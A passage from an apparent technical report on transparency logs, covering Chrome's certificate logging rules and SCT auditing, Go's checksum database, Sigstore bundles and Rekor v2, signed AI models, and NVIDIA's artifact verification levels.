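In the September week, users clicked through 49.0% of the logging errors, compared with 28.2% of all certificate errors that Chrome allowed them to bypass. Of the ten websites that caused the most logging errors, eight belonged to governments, and none of the ten sent any SCTs. These were probably genuine websites with careless certificate authorities, but a user would see the same page in a real attack with an unlogged certificate. In a Chrome help forum, 19% of the discussions about these errors mentioned that the website worked in another browser. Users can override the check except on websites with certain security settings, such as an instruction that browsers always use an encrypted connection.

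The check itself is quick. In September 2018, verifying a connection's SCTs took a median of 1.1 milliseconds.

### Logging as a duty of the authority

Until 2026, Google's rules allowed an authority to issue a public certificate without logging it, although Chrome would refuse the certificate. Some customers asked for unlogged certificates to keep the names of internal servers secret. These certificates worked in programs that don't check for SCTs.

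Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required every authority whose certificates Chrome trusts to enter each precertificate in at least one log that Chrome recognises before issuing the certificate. An authority that fails to do so must report the failure publicly, and Google may remove it from Chrome's list of trusted authorities. DigiCert (2026), a large authority, announced that two weeks before the deadline it would stop letting customers opt out of logging. DigiCert also says that Google requires authorities to log the final certificates, but the policy only recommends doing so, within 24 hours of issue.

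An authority's duty to log certificates is separate from Chrome's rule for accepting them. An authority that logs a precertificate once and embeds a single SCT has fulfilled its duty, but Chrome will still refuse the certificate. Because of the duty, an unlogged certificate is now evidence of a breach wherever someone finds it. Monitors also see certificates intended only for programs that don't check for SCTs. But someone who steals an authority's key can still issue unlogged certificates that those programs will accept.

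### The promise and the gap after it

Chrome verifies each SCT's signature but doesn't check at connection time that the log has added the certificate as promised. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes this gap. Apple allows a log of the original type up to 24 hours to add a certificate, so an attacker could obtain a certificate and finish using it before an honest log publishes it. Apple's rules and Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* give newer logs, which follow the static-ct-api specification, at most one minute. The shorter deadline removes most of this delay for honest logs, but it doesn't help if a log's operator never intends to add the certificate.

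A browser could request an inclusion proof from the log each time, but the request would reveal to the log's operator which website the user is visiting. Even a correctly run log might not have a proof yet for a new certificate.

Google tests the logs by submitting its own certificates and checking that they appear. Ristić notes that this catches only accidental failures, since colluding operators can log the test certificates and hide the one used in an attack. To guard against collusion, Google initially required every certificate to have an SCT from one of Google's own logs, so an attacker would have needed Google's help or one of its keys. It dropped this requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022, once it had another way to catch broken promises.

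The replacement, SCT auditing, checks a random sample of the SCTs that browsers encounter. Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, surveyed the proposed designs and found that none dealt with all the practical constraints, such as the limited power of some devices and the loss of privacy when one user makes many queries. In 2021 Google began collecting a sample of SCTs from the browsers of users who had turned on Enhanced Safe Browsing, an optional protection that already shares browsing data with Google. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, then proposed to include everyone who hadn't switched off Safe Browsing altogether, using a method that he called more private but not perfectly so. The browser sends only the first part of a hash, and Google returns the endings of all the logged hashes that begin the same way. If none matches the browser's own hash,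 the browser reports the SCT in full.

Auditing has found real failures. According to Thompson (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, it detected SCTs from a log called Sabre 2025h1 that had missed its deadline for adding the certificates. Thompson works on Chrome and mentions an initial sampling rate of one in 10,000, as well as a rate of one in 1,000 from an earlier privacy analysis. At the lower rate, if n people each encounter a hidden certificate once, the probability that at least one of their browsers checks it is

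```
1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n
```

For 100 victims this is about 1%, and for 10,000 victims about 63%. Auditing is therefore a serious threat to someone who intercepts a whole country's traffic, but hardly one to someone who attacks a single journalist. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can also block the report. Chrome retries for about five days, so the attacker has to keep blocking it for that long or take over the computer in the meantime. The victim has already used the false website by the time anyone investigates.

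### Who is exempt

Chrome's rule covers only authorities that the browser trusts by default. Many companies run a private authority for their internal servers and install its root certificate, which contains the authority's public key, on their employees' computers. Chrome doesn't require SCTs for certificates from such an authority, which the public logs wouldn't accept anyway, according to the Chromium project's documentation. The exemption is sensible for a company's internal network, but it also means that anyone who can install a root certificate on a computer, whether an employer or a criminal, can intercept its connections without leaving an entry in any log.

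Administrators can also switch off the requirement for certificates from public authorities. One Chrome policy lists exempt domains and another lists exempt keys, which can belong to a single server or, under certain conditions, to an authority. Apple has a similar device-management setting for its devices, and it rejects exemptions as broad as `.com` or `.co.uk`. In Chrome's list, `.example.com` exempts only `example.com` and not its subdomains, while in Apple's a leading dot matches subdomains. An administrator who copies a list from one system to the other could therefore exempt servers they meant to protect.

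Chrome does not support removing domain names from the logged copy of a certificate, because an attacker or a dishonest certificate authority could do the same. The Chromium project suggests wildcard certificates, which cover every name directly below a domain, so that the log shows `*.internal.example.com` instead of the names of individual servers.

Other programs built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, don't enforce the requirement by default. Chromium's developers strongly urge anyone making such a program to contact them before turning it on, because a program that can't update quickly and reliably would put the whole system of logs at risk. Chrome stops enforcing the requirement if its list of logs is 70 days old.

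### Merkle Tree Certificates

Google plans to replace SCTs with the inclusion proofs in the IETF's Merkle Tree Certificates. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says Chrome has no immediate plan to accept conventional public certificates with large quantum-resistant signatures. In the new system, each authority keeps its own log of everything it issues and signs the root of a tree that may cover millions of certificates.

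Merkle Tree Certificates come in two forms. The full form, called a standalone certificate, includes signatures and works as soon as the authority issues it. The short form, called a landmark-relative certificate, has no signatures and depends on landmarks, which are points in the log's growth whose hashes browsers have already downloaded. In the eight-entry tree in the previous section, a browser that already trusted the hash n4567 could verify the entry d5 with just h4 and n67. For a tree of about eight million certificates, such a proof takes 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. Two ML-DSA-44 signatures would add 4,840 bytes.

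The short form fails if the browser hasn't fetched the landmark it needs, either because the certificate is too new or because the browser has been offline. A July 2026 draft from the IETF restricts the short form to "up-to-date relying parties and older certificates". The authority gives the website both forms, the browser indicates which landmarks it knows, and the website sends the standalone certificate if the browser lacks the right landmark. An isolated device could use only the standalone form, which it could check like any other proof bundle.

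Google's claim that it will be impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree depends on outsiders, because an authority could build a private tree and sign its root. Clements (2026) explains in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that Chrome will require at least two signatures on a standalone certificate, one from the authority and one from a mirror. A mirror is a witness that also keeps a copy of the log's entries, which makes it much harder to hide an entry from monitors. For the short form of certificate, Google's servers check that the log has a mirror before browsers trust its landmarks.

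An attacker who has an authority's key would therefore need only one dishonest mirror to get a hidden standalone certificate past Chrome, whereas today the attacker needs SCTs from logs run by two different operators. By that measure, the new system is easier to defeat. Its advantages are that nobody has to wait to find out whether a log has published a certificate as promised, and that an attack using the short form would have to deceive Google's servers as well as the victim's browser.

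None of this has replaced SCTs yet. In Google's current trial with Cloudflare, a conventional certificate backs every connection that uses the new kind. In May 2026, Clements wrote that authorities and log operators already in Chrome could apply from July to join a test, and that Chrome 151 should support both forms. The test certificates can last at most 7 or 47 days, depending on their type, and Chrome trusts them only if configured to. Google plans to invite established log operators to start issuing public Merkle Tree Certificates in the first quarter of 2027, and to open a new list of trusted authorities to others in the third quarter. Its existing list will continue alongside the new one.

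## The Go command, which looks each module up in a log

The go command, the standard tool for building Go programs, is stricter than Chrome, which accepts a log's promise to publish a certificate. Before it uses new third-party code, the go command downloads parts of a public log and checks that the code's hash is already there.

### The first download

Go programmers share code as modules, which are versioned collections of packages. Each project's go.sum file lists a SHA-256 hash for every module version the project uses. If a server later delivers different code under the same version number, the hashes don't match and the build stops.

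This protects every download except the first. When a developer added a module or upgraded to a new version, go.sum had no line for it, so the go command accepted whatever arrived and recorded its hash as the correct one, even if an attacker had substituted malicious code. Cox and Valsorda compare this to SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, which trusts a server's key on first use. They consider the risk greater for Go because developers download new module versions far more often than they connect to unknown servers. Hockman (2019), in *Module Mirror and Checksum Database Launched*, adds that nobody compared one project's go.sum lines with another's, so a proxy (a server that passes on copies of modules) could send malicious code to a single target.

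Cox and Valsorda define the correct code for a version as the code that everyone else downloads. Under this definition, authors don't have to manage signing keys, and even they can't change a version after release. Valsorda, who opened the public discussion of the idea in 2018 under the name FiloSottile, doubted that authors' signatures would add much, because he expected most authors would just sign whatever was in their online repository.

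The Go checksum database is a public log of go.sum lines for all public modules. Google runs it at sum.golang.org, and the go command has used it by default since version 1.13, released in 2019.

### One download, step by step

Suppose a developer uses `go get` to add version 1.4.0 of a module called Gin. The command downloads the module, normally from Google's proxy, and computes its hash. If go.sum already has a line for this version, the command compares the hashes and doesn't contact the database. Otherwise it looks the version up. A user posted the database's reply for Gin in October 2019, shown here with shortened hashes:

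```
13914
github.com/gin-gonic/gin v1.4.0 h1:3tMoCC...
github.com/gin-gonic/gin v1.4.0/go.mod h1:OW2EZn...

go.sum database tree
338124
Gsz639...

— sum.golang.org Az3grj...
```

The first number is the record's position in the log. The next two lines are the go.sum lines, one for the module's source code and one for the file that lists its own dependencies. The rest is a checkpoint of the log at 338,124 entries, with the database's signature. The command then does the following:

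1. It verifies the signature with the database's public key.
2. It checks that this checkpoint is consistent with the latest one it remembers.
3. It computes the root hash from record 13,914 and 19 other hashes, and compares the result with the root hash in the checkpoint.
4. It compares the hash in the record with the hash of the downloaded code.
5. It adds the new lines to go.sum.

The checkpoint in a reply can be slightly out of date, as long as it is recent enough to include the record. The log's latest checkpoint covered 338,145 entries at the time. The client checks that the shorter log is the beginning of the longer one.

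If the log has no record of a version, the database's server fetches the code from its source and logs it before replying. Authors therefore don't have to submit anything, and anyone can create an entry by requesting a version that isn't logged yet. reverse.put.as' *abusing go infrastructure* (2024) describes more than 70,000 entries for a Homebrew repository that contained no Go code. An entry is evidence of what the server found under a certain name and version, but it isn't evidence that the author meant to release that code.

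### Tiles

The server divides the tree into fixed blocks called tiles, and the client downloads the tiles that contain the hashes it needs, so the server doesn't compute a proof for each client. If tiles are eight levels high, for example, a complete one holds 256 hashes, or 8 kilobytes. A complete tile never changes, so other servers can store and deliver copies, which makes logs cheaper to run, according to Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*.

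Tiles also make it harder to single out a victim. A client that asks a server to compute a proof has to send the size of the log it remembers. Cox and Valsorda point out that an attacker could show the victim only even sizes and everyone else only odd ones, then recognise the victim by the size in its next request. A request for a complete tile doesn't reveal that size.

### When the lookup fails

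Cox and Valsorda made a failed lookup stop the download both to defeat attackers who block the connection and to protect privacy. A developer who forgets to mark a company's internal module as private sends its name to Google's server. If the build continued after the lookup failed, the developer might never notice and keep sending such names.

In the public discussion, a participant suggested sending and storing only hashes of module names. Valsorda replied that monitors need the names themselves, for example to email an author about every new module under the author's name. He added that outsiders could guess most hashed names anyway.

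The go command has not always enforced this rule correctly. According to a vulnerability report from Go (2026), the command could treat a reply with no entry for the module as a successful check, so a malicious proxy could get altered code accepted. In August 2026, the Go Security team's *[security] Vulnerabilities in golang.org/x/mod* (2026) announced fixes for two more flaws. One let a malicious proxy deliver a module that wasn't in the log, and the other let a proxy and a database do so together. Monitors couldn't have detected either attack by reading the log. OSV's *GO-2026-6179* (2026) lists all versions before the fixes as affected by the first of these flaws, which suggests the check had been incomplete for years.

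With the default settings, an attacker would have had to control Google's proxy or the victim's connection to it. Upgrading Go fixes the flaws, but a project that used an untrusted proxy also has to rebuild its go.sum file, because the command accepts the lines already there. If a device had the same mistake in permanent memory, it could not be fixed.

### The checkpoint that the client remembers

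The go command keeps its latest checkpoint in a file. `go clean -modcache` deletes downloaded modules and cached pieces of the log but not this file, which the user can delete only by hand. If routine cleaning removed the file, the database's operator could show someone a false history once and return to the real log after the next cleaning.

Suppose the operator wants to give one developer a malicious version of a module. He adds a false record to a private copy of the log and signs a checkpoint for it. The developer's go command accepts the checkpoint and remembers it. The next day, the developer adds another module. The real log has grown but doesn't contain the false record, so no consistency proof can connect the real log to the remembered checkpoint. The operator therefore has to keep extending the private copy with every genuine module the developer looks up.

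A single reply from the real log makes the build fail and exposes the attack. The developer might get one by switching to a different proxy. Cox and Valsorda expected many proxies to relay the database, so the attacker would have to compromise every proxy the victim might use and recognise the victim at each.

This defence has two weaknesses. A new computer has no saved checkpoint, so it must again take its first lookup on trust. And once the malicious module runs on the developer's computer, it can replace the saved checkpoint with one from the real log, unless the computer keeps the checkpoint in tamper-resistant memory. Witnesses store their records of the log on other people's computers, where the module can't reach them.

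### Building without a network

While go.sum is up to date, the go command never contacts the database, so a developer can rebuild a project offline from the modules already on the laptop. Many projects also "vendor" their dependencies, meaning they include copies of the source code. Such a build relies on earlier checks and on nobody having altered the files since. Cox and Valsorda expected automated build servers to work this way too. The developer builds a change first, which updates go.sum, and the server then refuses to build if a line is missing.

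A new dependency does require the log. In a company network that blocks direct connections, a proxy can relay the database's replies. The go command first checks whether the proxy offers this service. If it does, the command sends all its queries there and never falls back to a direct connection. The proxy can delay or withhold replies. Barring flaws like those of 2026, it can't forge them, because the go command itself checks the signature and the hashes.

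A proxy can also hold a copy of the whole log. Cox and Valsorda estimated 200 bytes per entry, so the 50 million entries of February 2026 would take up about 10 gigabytes. Someone could carry that copy into an isolated network on a memory stick, and the computers inside could then authenticate any module logged before the copy was made. The network wouldn't need a separate proof for each module, but someone would have to bring in a new copy whenever a developer needed a more recently logged module. Without a connection or a copy of the log, a computer can't authenticate a new dependency, and `go get` fails.

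Even with a connection, an inclusion proof doesn't show that a version is the latest. As Valsorda notes, the database can't efficiently prove that a proxy's list of versions is complete, so a proxy can hide a security fix.

### Opting out

Some users have good reasons to switch the lookup off. The database can't fetch a company's internal modules, for example, so without an exemption every new one would cause an error. The go command has these settings:

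| Setting | Effect | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| `GONOSUMDB`, with a list of names | No lookup for matching modules | The check on the first download of those modules |
| `GOPRIVATE`, with a list of names | No lookup and no proxy for matching modules | The same check, and the proxy's stored copies |
| `GOSUMDB=off` | No lookup for any module | The check on every first download |

In all three cases, go.sum still protects later downloads. The lists match the beginnings of module names, so a developer who exempts everything on `github.com` to cover one private repository also exempts a large share of public Go code. Users can also set `GOSUMDB` to a different database and key, and then they rely on that database's operator instead of Google.

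These settings are environment variables, which any program running under the developer's account can change. That is acceptable in a tool meant to protect developers from other people, but it would be a serious flaw in a device meant to restrain its owner.

### Who audits the database

A record can have a valid inclusion proof even if the log contains another record for the same version. Google could log the genuine hash, add a malicious one later, and send the second record to a victim with a valid proof. Only someone who reads the whole log would notice the conflicting records.

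An auditor called Source Spotter has done this since 2020. Its developer, who doesn't work for Google, describes it in *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (agwa.name, 2025). On 15 February 2026, Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* showed all 50,138,204 entries as verified and listed no duplicate records or inconsistent checkpoints. Others can repeat the search for conflicting versions with an open-source tool documented on pkg.go.dev.

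The result is good evidence that the public log is clean, but much weaker evidence that nobody has received a private version, because Source Spotter can find one only if it receives the victim's checkpoint. Any user can upload the checkpoint stored by their go command, and Source Spotter reports whether it is consistent, inconsistent or still pending. But users have to do this themselves, and a victim has no particular reason to.

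Source Spotter also checks releases of Go itself. Since version 1.21, the go command can download a newer version of Go and run it, and Google logs the hashes of these downloads in the same database. Source Spotter builds each version from source and compares the result with the logged hash. By October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 of them, although it had to strip Google's signatures from the macOS versions first. This connects the program that runs to source code people can read, which a logging check alone does not do. The audit also found an entry for "Go 1.9.2rc2", an invalid version number that Google had released by mistake and can't remove from the log.

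Witnesses could close the gap left by voluntary uploads. The witness software on pkg.go.dev now includes a component that passes on the Go database's checkpoints so outsiders can cosign them. But the original design requires only the database's own signature, and there is no sign that the go command now requires cosignatures. If it did, even a new computer with no remembered checkpoint would have some protection against a split view.

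### A malicious module in the log

In November 2021, an attacker published a module called `github.com/boltdb-go/bolt`, imitating the name of `github.com/boltdb/bolt`, a database module that 8,367 other packages depend on. The imitation worked as a database but also contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Once Google's proxy had stored version 1.3.1, the attacker replaced the code on GitHub with harmless code under the same version number. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) revealed the deception more than three years later.

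The logging check had worked correctly throughout. Everyone who asked the proxy for version 1.3.1 received the same malicious code, and its hash matched the log. In his title, Boychenko blames the proxy's permanent storage, though he writes that the module system was functioning as intended. Valsorda argues in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* that the attacker really exploited GitHub's website, which displays the repository's current contents without comparing them to the database.

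Valsorda has the better argument. Anyone who fetched the module directly from GitHub after the switch would have received an error, because the harmless code didn't match the logged hash. Reviewers were misled because they read the code in a browser, so Valsorda advises them to download it with the go command instead. In *cmd/go*, Esra-Al (2024) proposes adding a command that would compare a local repository with the database, and the Go project has accepted the proposal.

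Email alerts to authors probably wouldn't have caught the module, because BoltDB's maintainers would have received alerts about new versions under their own name, and the attacker published under his. Boychenko's employer, Socket, credits its AI scanner, which examines the code that users install. Socket sells the scanner, but a person or a program had to read the code to find this backdoor. Boychenko asked for the module to be removed from Google's proxy, which would stop the default downloads but leave the log entry in place.

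## Sigstore bundles, which carry the proof with the file

A computer downloading a Go module for the first time needs the log, or a copy of it, to authenticate the module. Sigstore, an open-source project with a public signing service, instead packs the evidence into a small file called a bundle, which developers distribute with their software. A bundle also identifies who signed the software, which Go's database doesn't record.

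### Signing with a one-time key

Sigstore's users sign with temporary keys, so they don't have to guard a secret key for years. Under Sigstore's *Spec*, the specification for programs that sign and verify, a signer logs in with an existing account and receives a token as proof. The signing program generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to the account and expires within minutes, and submits it to a certificate log. The program then signs the file and gets a signed statement of the time. It sends the signature, the certificate and usually just a hash of the file to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures. The program should destroy the key pair afterwards.

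The account can belong to a machine. According to Sigstore, in the most popular arrangement an automated build system signs the file, and the certificate names a build script instead of a person.

A thief who copies the one-time key has only minutes to use it, so the developer's account is a better target. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that Fulcio treats a valid login token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of ownership. An attacker who takes over the account can therefore get genuine certificates in the developer's name, and only someone who monitors the logs for that name will notice.

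### The parts of a bundle

A bundle is a text file in the JSON format, usually with a name ending in `.sigstore.json`. Version 0.3 has this structure, with a few minor fields left out:

```
mediaType                      format and version
verificationMaterial
   certificate                 one-time public key, signer's identity
   tlogEntries
      logId, logIndex          which log, and the entry's number
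      integratedTime           when the log added the entry
      inclusionPromise         the log's signature covering that time
      inclusionProof
         treeSize, rootHash    size and root hash of the log
         hashes                from the entry up to the root
         checkpoint            the log's signed statement of both
      canonicalizedBody        the entry itself
   timestampVerificationData   signed time from a separate service
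messageSignature               signature on the file
   or dsseEnvelope             signed statement about the file
```

The last part takes one of two forms. A `messageSignature` is an ordinary signature on the file. A `dsseEnvelope` contains an attestation, a signed statement about the file, such as which repository and build it came from. Sigstore's *package v1* allows exactly one signature per envelope, so a device that required approvals from two people would need two bundles. The field definitions in Sigstore (2022) allow a checkpoint to contain signatures other than the log's, so witnesses' cosignatures would fit into the existing format.

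As with a Sigsum proof, the verifier gets its trusted keys from outside the bundle. It reads Fulcio's root certificate and the log's public key from a separate file, usually called `trusted_root.json`.

Version 0.1 bundles could contain a promise without an inclusion proof. Sigstore's *bundle.go*, part of a library for checking bundles, rejects newer bundles whose log entry lacks the proof. But this check applies only when the bundle has a log entry, so a program that needs proof of logging must also require an entry.

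### Checking a bundle without a network

Suppose a project signs `app.zip` at 12:03 on 1 June 2026, using a certificate valid from 12:00 to 12:10, and an isolated computer receives the file in 2029. The computer has the file, the bundle, a trusted root file and a policy that names the expected signer. It goes through these steps and stops at the first failure:

1. **Time of signing.** It verifies the timestamp service's signature and reads the time, 12:03.
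2. **Certificate chain.** It checks that the signer's certificate leads to a trusted Fulcio root and that every certificate in the chain was valid at 12:03. It also verifies the SCT in the certificate, which is the certificate log's promise to add it.
3. **Expected identity.** It compares the account and the login provider in the certificate with its policy.
4. **Inclusion proof and checkpoint.** It computes the root hash from the log entry and the proof, compares the result with the checkpoint, and verifies the log's signature on the checkpoint.
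5. **Contents of the entry.** It checks that the entry contains the same signature and certificate as the bundle, and the hash of the right file. Otherwise an attacker could attach a genuine proof for an unrelated entry.
6. **Signature and file hash.** It hashes `app.zip` and verifies the signature with the key in the certificate. If the bundle contains an attestation, the hash must match the one in the signed statement.

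Under the specification for the first version of Rekor, offline verifiers check only the log's signed promise, while connected verifiers check the inclusion proof. Newer bundles contain the proof and the checkpoint, so an offline computer can do step 4 too.

Programmers can get these steps wrong. A 2024 security advisory, copied in Corgea's *sigstore-java has a vulnerability with bundle verification*, reported that Sigstore's Java library accepted bundles with an invalid signature on the checkpoint. An inclusion proof could therefore pass even if it was unrelated to the real log, although the advisory says other checks reduced the danger.

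Step 3 depends on the user to specify which signer to expect. Anyone with a suitable account can get a certificate, so a malware author can produce a valid bundle in their own name. In an example from Sigstore, the user expects a particular release script on the main branch of the repository `sigstore/sigstore-js`, with GitHub's build service as the login provider. The check fails for a bundle from any other script or branch.

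The certificate log in step 2 gives some extra protection, even though an isolated computer has only the log's promise. Someone who took over the project's account and also stole Rekor's key could sign a private checkpoint for a malicious file. But if Fulcio and its certificate log worked correctly, the certificate would be in that log, where the project could find it. Sigstore runs both logs for the public service, so a serious break-in there might compromise both.

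### Why an expired certificate is still acceptable

By 2029, the certificate in the example has been expired for three years, so a conventional check would reject it. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, signers usually get around this by using certificates that last for months or years and periodically signing the file again. Sigstore instead checks that the certificate was valid when the signer used it.

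The timestamp service signs a hash of the signature together with the time, so the signature must have existed by then. If someone steals the one-time key and signs malware with it at 13:00, after the certificate has expired, an honest service will certify 13:00 and step 2 will fail. The thief would need a service that backdates timestamps. An isolated computer can compare the timestamp with the certificate's expiry time even if its own clock is wrong, because both times come from the bundle.

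The first version of the Rekor log can supply the time itself, but Sigstore acknowledges that outsiders can't verify that time and that the operator could change it without detection, because it isn't part of the log's tree. The time is only as trustworthy as the signature that covers it in the `inclusionPromise` field, and Sigstore tells verifiers to ignore the time if that field is missing. Bundles from this version may therefore still need a promise alongside the inclusion proof. Sigstore's Python program rejects a bundle if it finds no source of trusted time.

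### Rekor v2

In October 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that a redesigned log was generally available. It differs from the old one in several ways that matter to verifiers and monitors:

| | Rekor v1 | Rekor v2 |
|---|---|---|
| How outsiders read the log | Requests for individual entries | Tiles, as in Go's database |
| Evidence after an upload | Signed promise and inclusion proof | Inclusion proof, after a few seconds |
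| Source of time | The log's own clock, or a timestamp authority | A separate timestamp authority |
| Searching for entries | A search index | No index yet |
| Default for new signatures | Yes | No |

The new log takes a few seconds to reply because it groups uploads and adds them to the tree before returning the proof. Sigstore advises signers to store that proof with the file, because the log no longer provides proofs on request. A client without the stored proof would have to compute it from the log's tiles, which an isolated computer can't download.

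When a separate authority supplies the time instead of the log, a thief who has only the log's key can't forge a timestamp. But Sigstore also runs the default timestamp authority. For independence, the signer has to use another organization's, such as DigiCert's or GitHub's, and the verifier has to require it.

The October announcement said witnessing would follow "soon". Since then there has been no clear sign that witnesses cosign Rekor's checkpoints. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, which documents how one of the company's tools uses the log, lists "integrated witnessing" as a feature, but this may just describe the design. For now, a device that requires cosignatures can't rely on the public service's bundles to include them.

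The switch to the new log as the default hasn't happened either. Sigstore planned to give out the new log's address by early 2026, according to its *rekor tiles*, and in a report to OpenSSF, the foundation that hosts the project, it still expected the change "in the coming months". It has since decided to keep v1 as the default "for the foreseeable future", according to its *rekor evolution*. The new log requires changes to client programs, as will signatures that resist quantum computers, and Sigstore wants to disrupt its users as few times as possible. Rekor v2 runs in production for anyone who chooses it.

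Older verifiers can't use the new bundles. NVIDIA requires version 3.0.1 or later of Cosign, Sigstore's main command-line program, to check its attestations from the new log, because earlier versions can't read the inclusion proof or the separate timestamp. An older verifier therefore rejects even a genuine file, which is safer than accepting it unchecked but still stops work. For this reason, Sigstore tells users to upgrade their verifiers before their signers. Sigstore's *Client statistics* (2025) records that in one week of autumn 2025, at least 26% of 15.7 million requests for Sigstore's key information came from programs that support the new log. The real share was probably higher because some programs didn't identify themselves correctly. A chip whose verifier can't be updated would refuse every new file after a change like this in signing.

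NVIDIA moved to the new log so that it could search for signatures made under its release identity that don't match any release. Such a signature would mean that someone had compromised the account or the key. The identity is the name of a build script, which the old log's index can't search for, so NVIDIA could find its entries only by reading the whole log. When NVIDIA measured this, it found that the log grew about 50 times faster than it could be read. A company that signs this way therefore could not in practice monitor the old log for its own name, even though anyone can read it. The new log's tiles made reading about 100 times faster, enough for a single program to keep up.

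### Carrying a bundle to an isolated computer

GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers attestations for software that people build on its servers, and GitHub documents how to check them offline. Someone with a connected computer first runs two commands, here for a made-up repository called `example/app`:

```
gh attestation download app.zip -R example/app
gh attestation trusted-root > trusted_root.jsonl
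```

The first command saves the bundle in a file named after the hash of `app.zip`, and the second saves the trusted root. The person then carries four things across: the file itself, the bundle, the trusted root file, and GitHub's command-line program, which does the checking. On the isolated computer, the command is

```
gh attestation verify app.zip -R example/app \
   --bundle (bundle file) \
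   --custom-trusted-root trusted_root.jsonl
```

The trusted root file has no expiry date, so files signed before someone created it will keep passing. The isolated computer can't learn that Sigstore or GitHub has revoked a key since then. GitHub recommends bringing a new copy with every import of newly signed files.

It also can't detect that a repository's name now belongs to a different repository. The offline command compares `example/app` with the name in the certificate, which was recorded at signing. If the original owner later renames the repository, someone else can take the old name, and attestations from both repositories will match. The connected computer avoids this when it downloads the bundle from GitHub, because GitHub supplies only attestations from the repository that currently has the name. A bundle from another source needs an extra check. Every repository has a number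 that stays the same when it is renamed, and a new repository that takes the old name has a different number. The person can look up the number online, carry it across as a fifth item, and compare it with the number in the certificate.

This procedure works well for an organisation protecting its isolated network from outsiders, but much less well for hardware that has to resist its own operators, because the person who brings the file also brings the verifier and the list of trusted keys.

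Public repositories use Sigstore's public service, and private ones use a separate Sigstore service that GitHub runs. A successful check for a private repository therefore isn't evidence of an entry in the public Rekor log.

### Tools that can verify and systems that refuse

Developers sign a lot of software with Sigstore. Its public log, Rekor, was growing by about 20 million entries a week in November 2025. Sigstore lists several large software collections that have adopted its attestations: Homebrew for Macs in May 2024, the Python collection PyPI in November 2024, and the Java collection Maven Central in January 2025.

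These dates mark when developers could start attaching or publishing evidence, not when installers began to refuse packages without it. PyPI, for example, lets maintainers submit attestations for others to verify but does not require them to. Nobody knows how often users verify the evidence. Sigstore can't count verifications because they need almost no contact with its servers.

Writing a program that can verify bundles is easy. git-pkgs' *sigstore* (May 2026), a small library, handles bundles from PyPI, Maven Central and the JavaScript and Rust collections with one function. No other public Go package used it at its release. The function checks the certificate chain, the inclusion proof, the signature and the file's hash, but its listed checks don't include the signer's identity. A program that relied on this function alone would accept malware that its author had signed and logged under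 his own name.

Verifiers also differ in whether they require logging. Sigstore's specification leaves this to the verifier's policy, and a verifier that relies on a separate timestamp can skip the log. In the Go library, according to Sigstore's *verification.md*, the programmer sets the requirement for a log entry when creating the verifier. "Verified with Sigstore" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the file is in a log. When users skipped the log check, a 2026 flaw caused Cosign to accept signatures even if an intermediate certificate in the chain had expired. The flaw is listed with Sigstore's *rekor* (2026), part of Cosign's documentation.

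The best place to reject software without a valid bundle is an admission controller. Companies often run their software on clusters, which are groups of computers managed by a program called Kubernetes, and an admission controller checks each request to start something on the cluster. An administrator has to install the controller and write the rule requiring a valid bundle, because the default is to let everything in.

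Petrov (2026), on the website of the admission controller Kyverno, describes setting up a private version of Sigstore for such a cluster, with its own certificate authority and log. Every environment that verifies signatures needs a copy of the trusted root file, and he found it inconvenient to distribute and update these copies by hand. A private log can help a company's security staff notice that someone has misused an employee's account, but it does nothing to restrain the company itself because outsiders can't read it.

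### Signed AI models

The largest part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces, and someone who alters them can change how the model behaves. In April 2025, Sigstore announced version 1.0 of model-signing, a program it developed with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer to sign and verify models. Model-signing builds on Sigstore's Python program, which always uses Rekor, so a signature it makes through Sigstore should come with a log entry.

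NVIDIA began signing models in NGC, its online catalogue, in July 2025. A month earlier, Sigstore had released a Kubernetes add-on that validates models on a cluster. The add-on is the closest thing to a logging check when a model is loaded, but it protects only clusters whose administrators have installed it. No AI chip or widely used program for running models appears to refuse unlogged models by default.

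### NVIDIA's cluster configurations

NVIDIA also uses Rekor for the configuration of AI clusters. Its tool `aicr` produces packages of configuration files and can sign them if the user chooses. Since the tool adopted Rekor v2, it has refused to sign for that log without a timestamp authority, because nobody could verify the result.

The checking is less strict. NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification* defines four levels of trust for a package:

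| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| `verified` | Checksums and all signatures are valid, the tool itself comes from NVIDIA's build system, and the package uses no outside data |
| `attested` | The signatures are valid, but the package uses outside data or the evidence about the tool is missing |
| `unverified` | Checksums are valid, but there are no signatures |
| `unknown` | Checksums are missing or wrong |

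By default, `aicr verify` works out the highest level a package could reach and requires that level. An unsigned package can reach only `unverified`, so it passes. NVIDIA chose this rule to avoid failing packages that someone deliberately left unsigned, and the tool leaves packages unsigned unless told otherwise. But under the rule as documented, an attacker can change a signed package, delete its signatures and recalculate the checksums, and the default check will accept the result as an unsigned package.

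If a package is signed, the tool requires a Rekor entry for it, and NVIDIA doesn't yet offer a way to turn that off. With the default settings, the tool would reject a package with a genuine signature but no log entry, yet accept an unsigned one.

A user can close this gap with the option `--min-trust-level verified`, which makes the command fail at any lower trust level. A deployment script can then stop before it changes the cluster. Whoever writes the script still decides whether to require the check, and nothing suggests that the cluster's own hardware or software requires it.

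NVIDIA also accepts test results from outside contributors, who sign them through Sigstore. An automated check makes sure that each contribution is filed under the signer it names, but a failed signature verification currently produces only a warning.

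## Boot loaders and signing devices that refuse unlogged firmware

The programs that verify Sigstore bundles run after a computer has started, but a logging check can also take place earlier, as part of secure boot.

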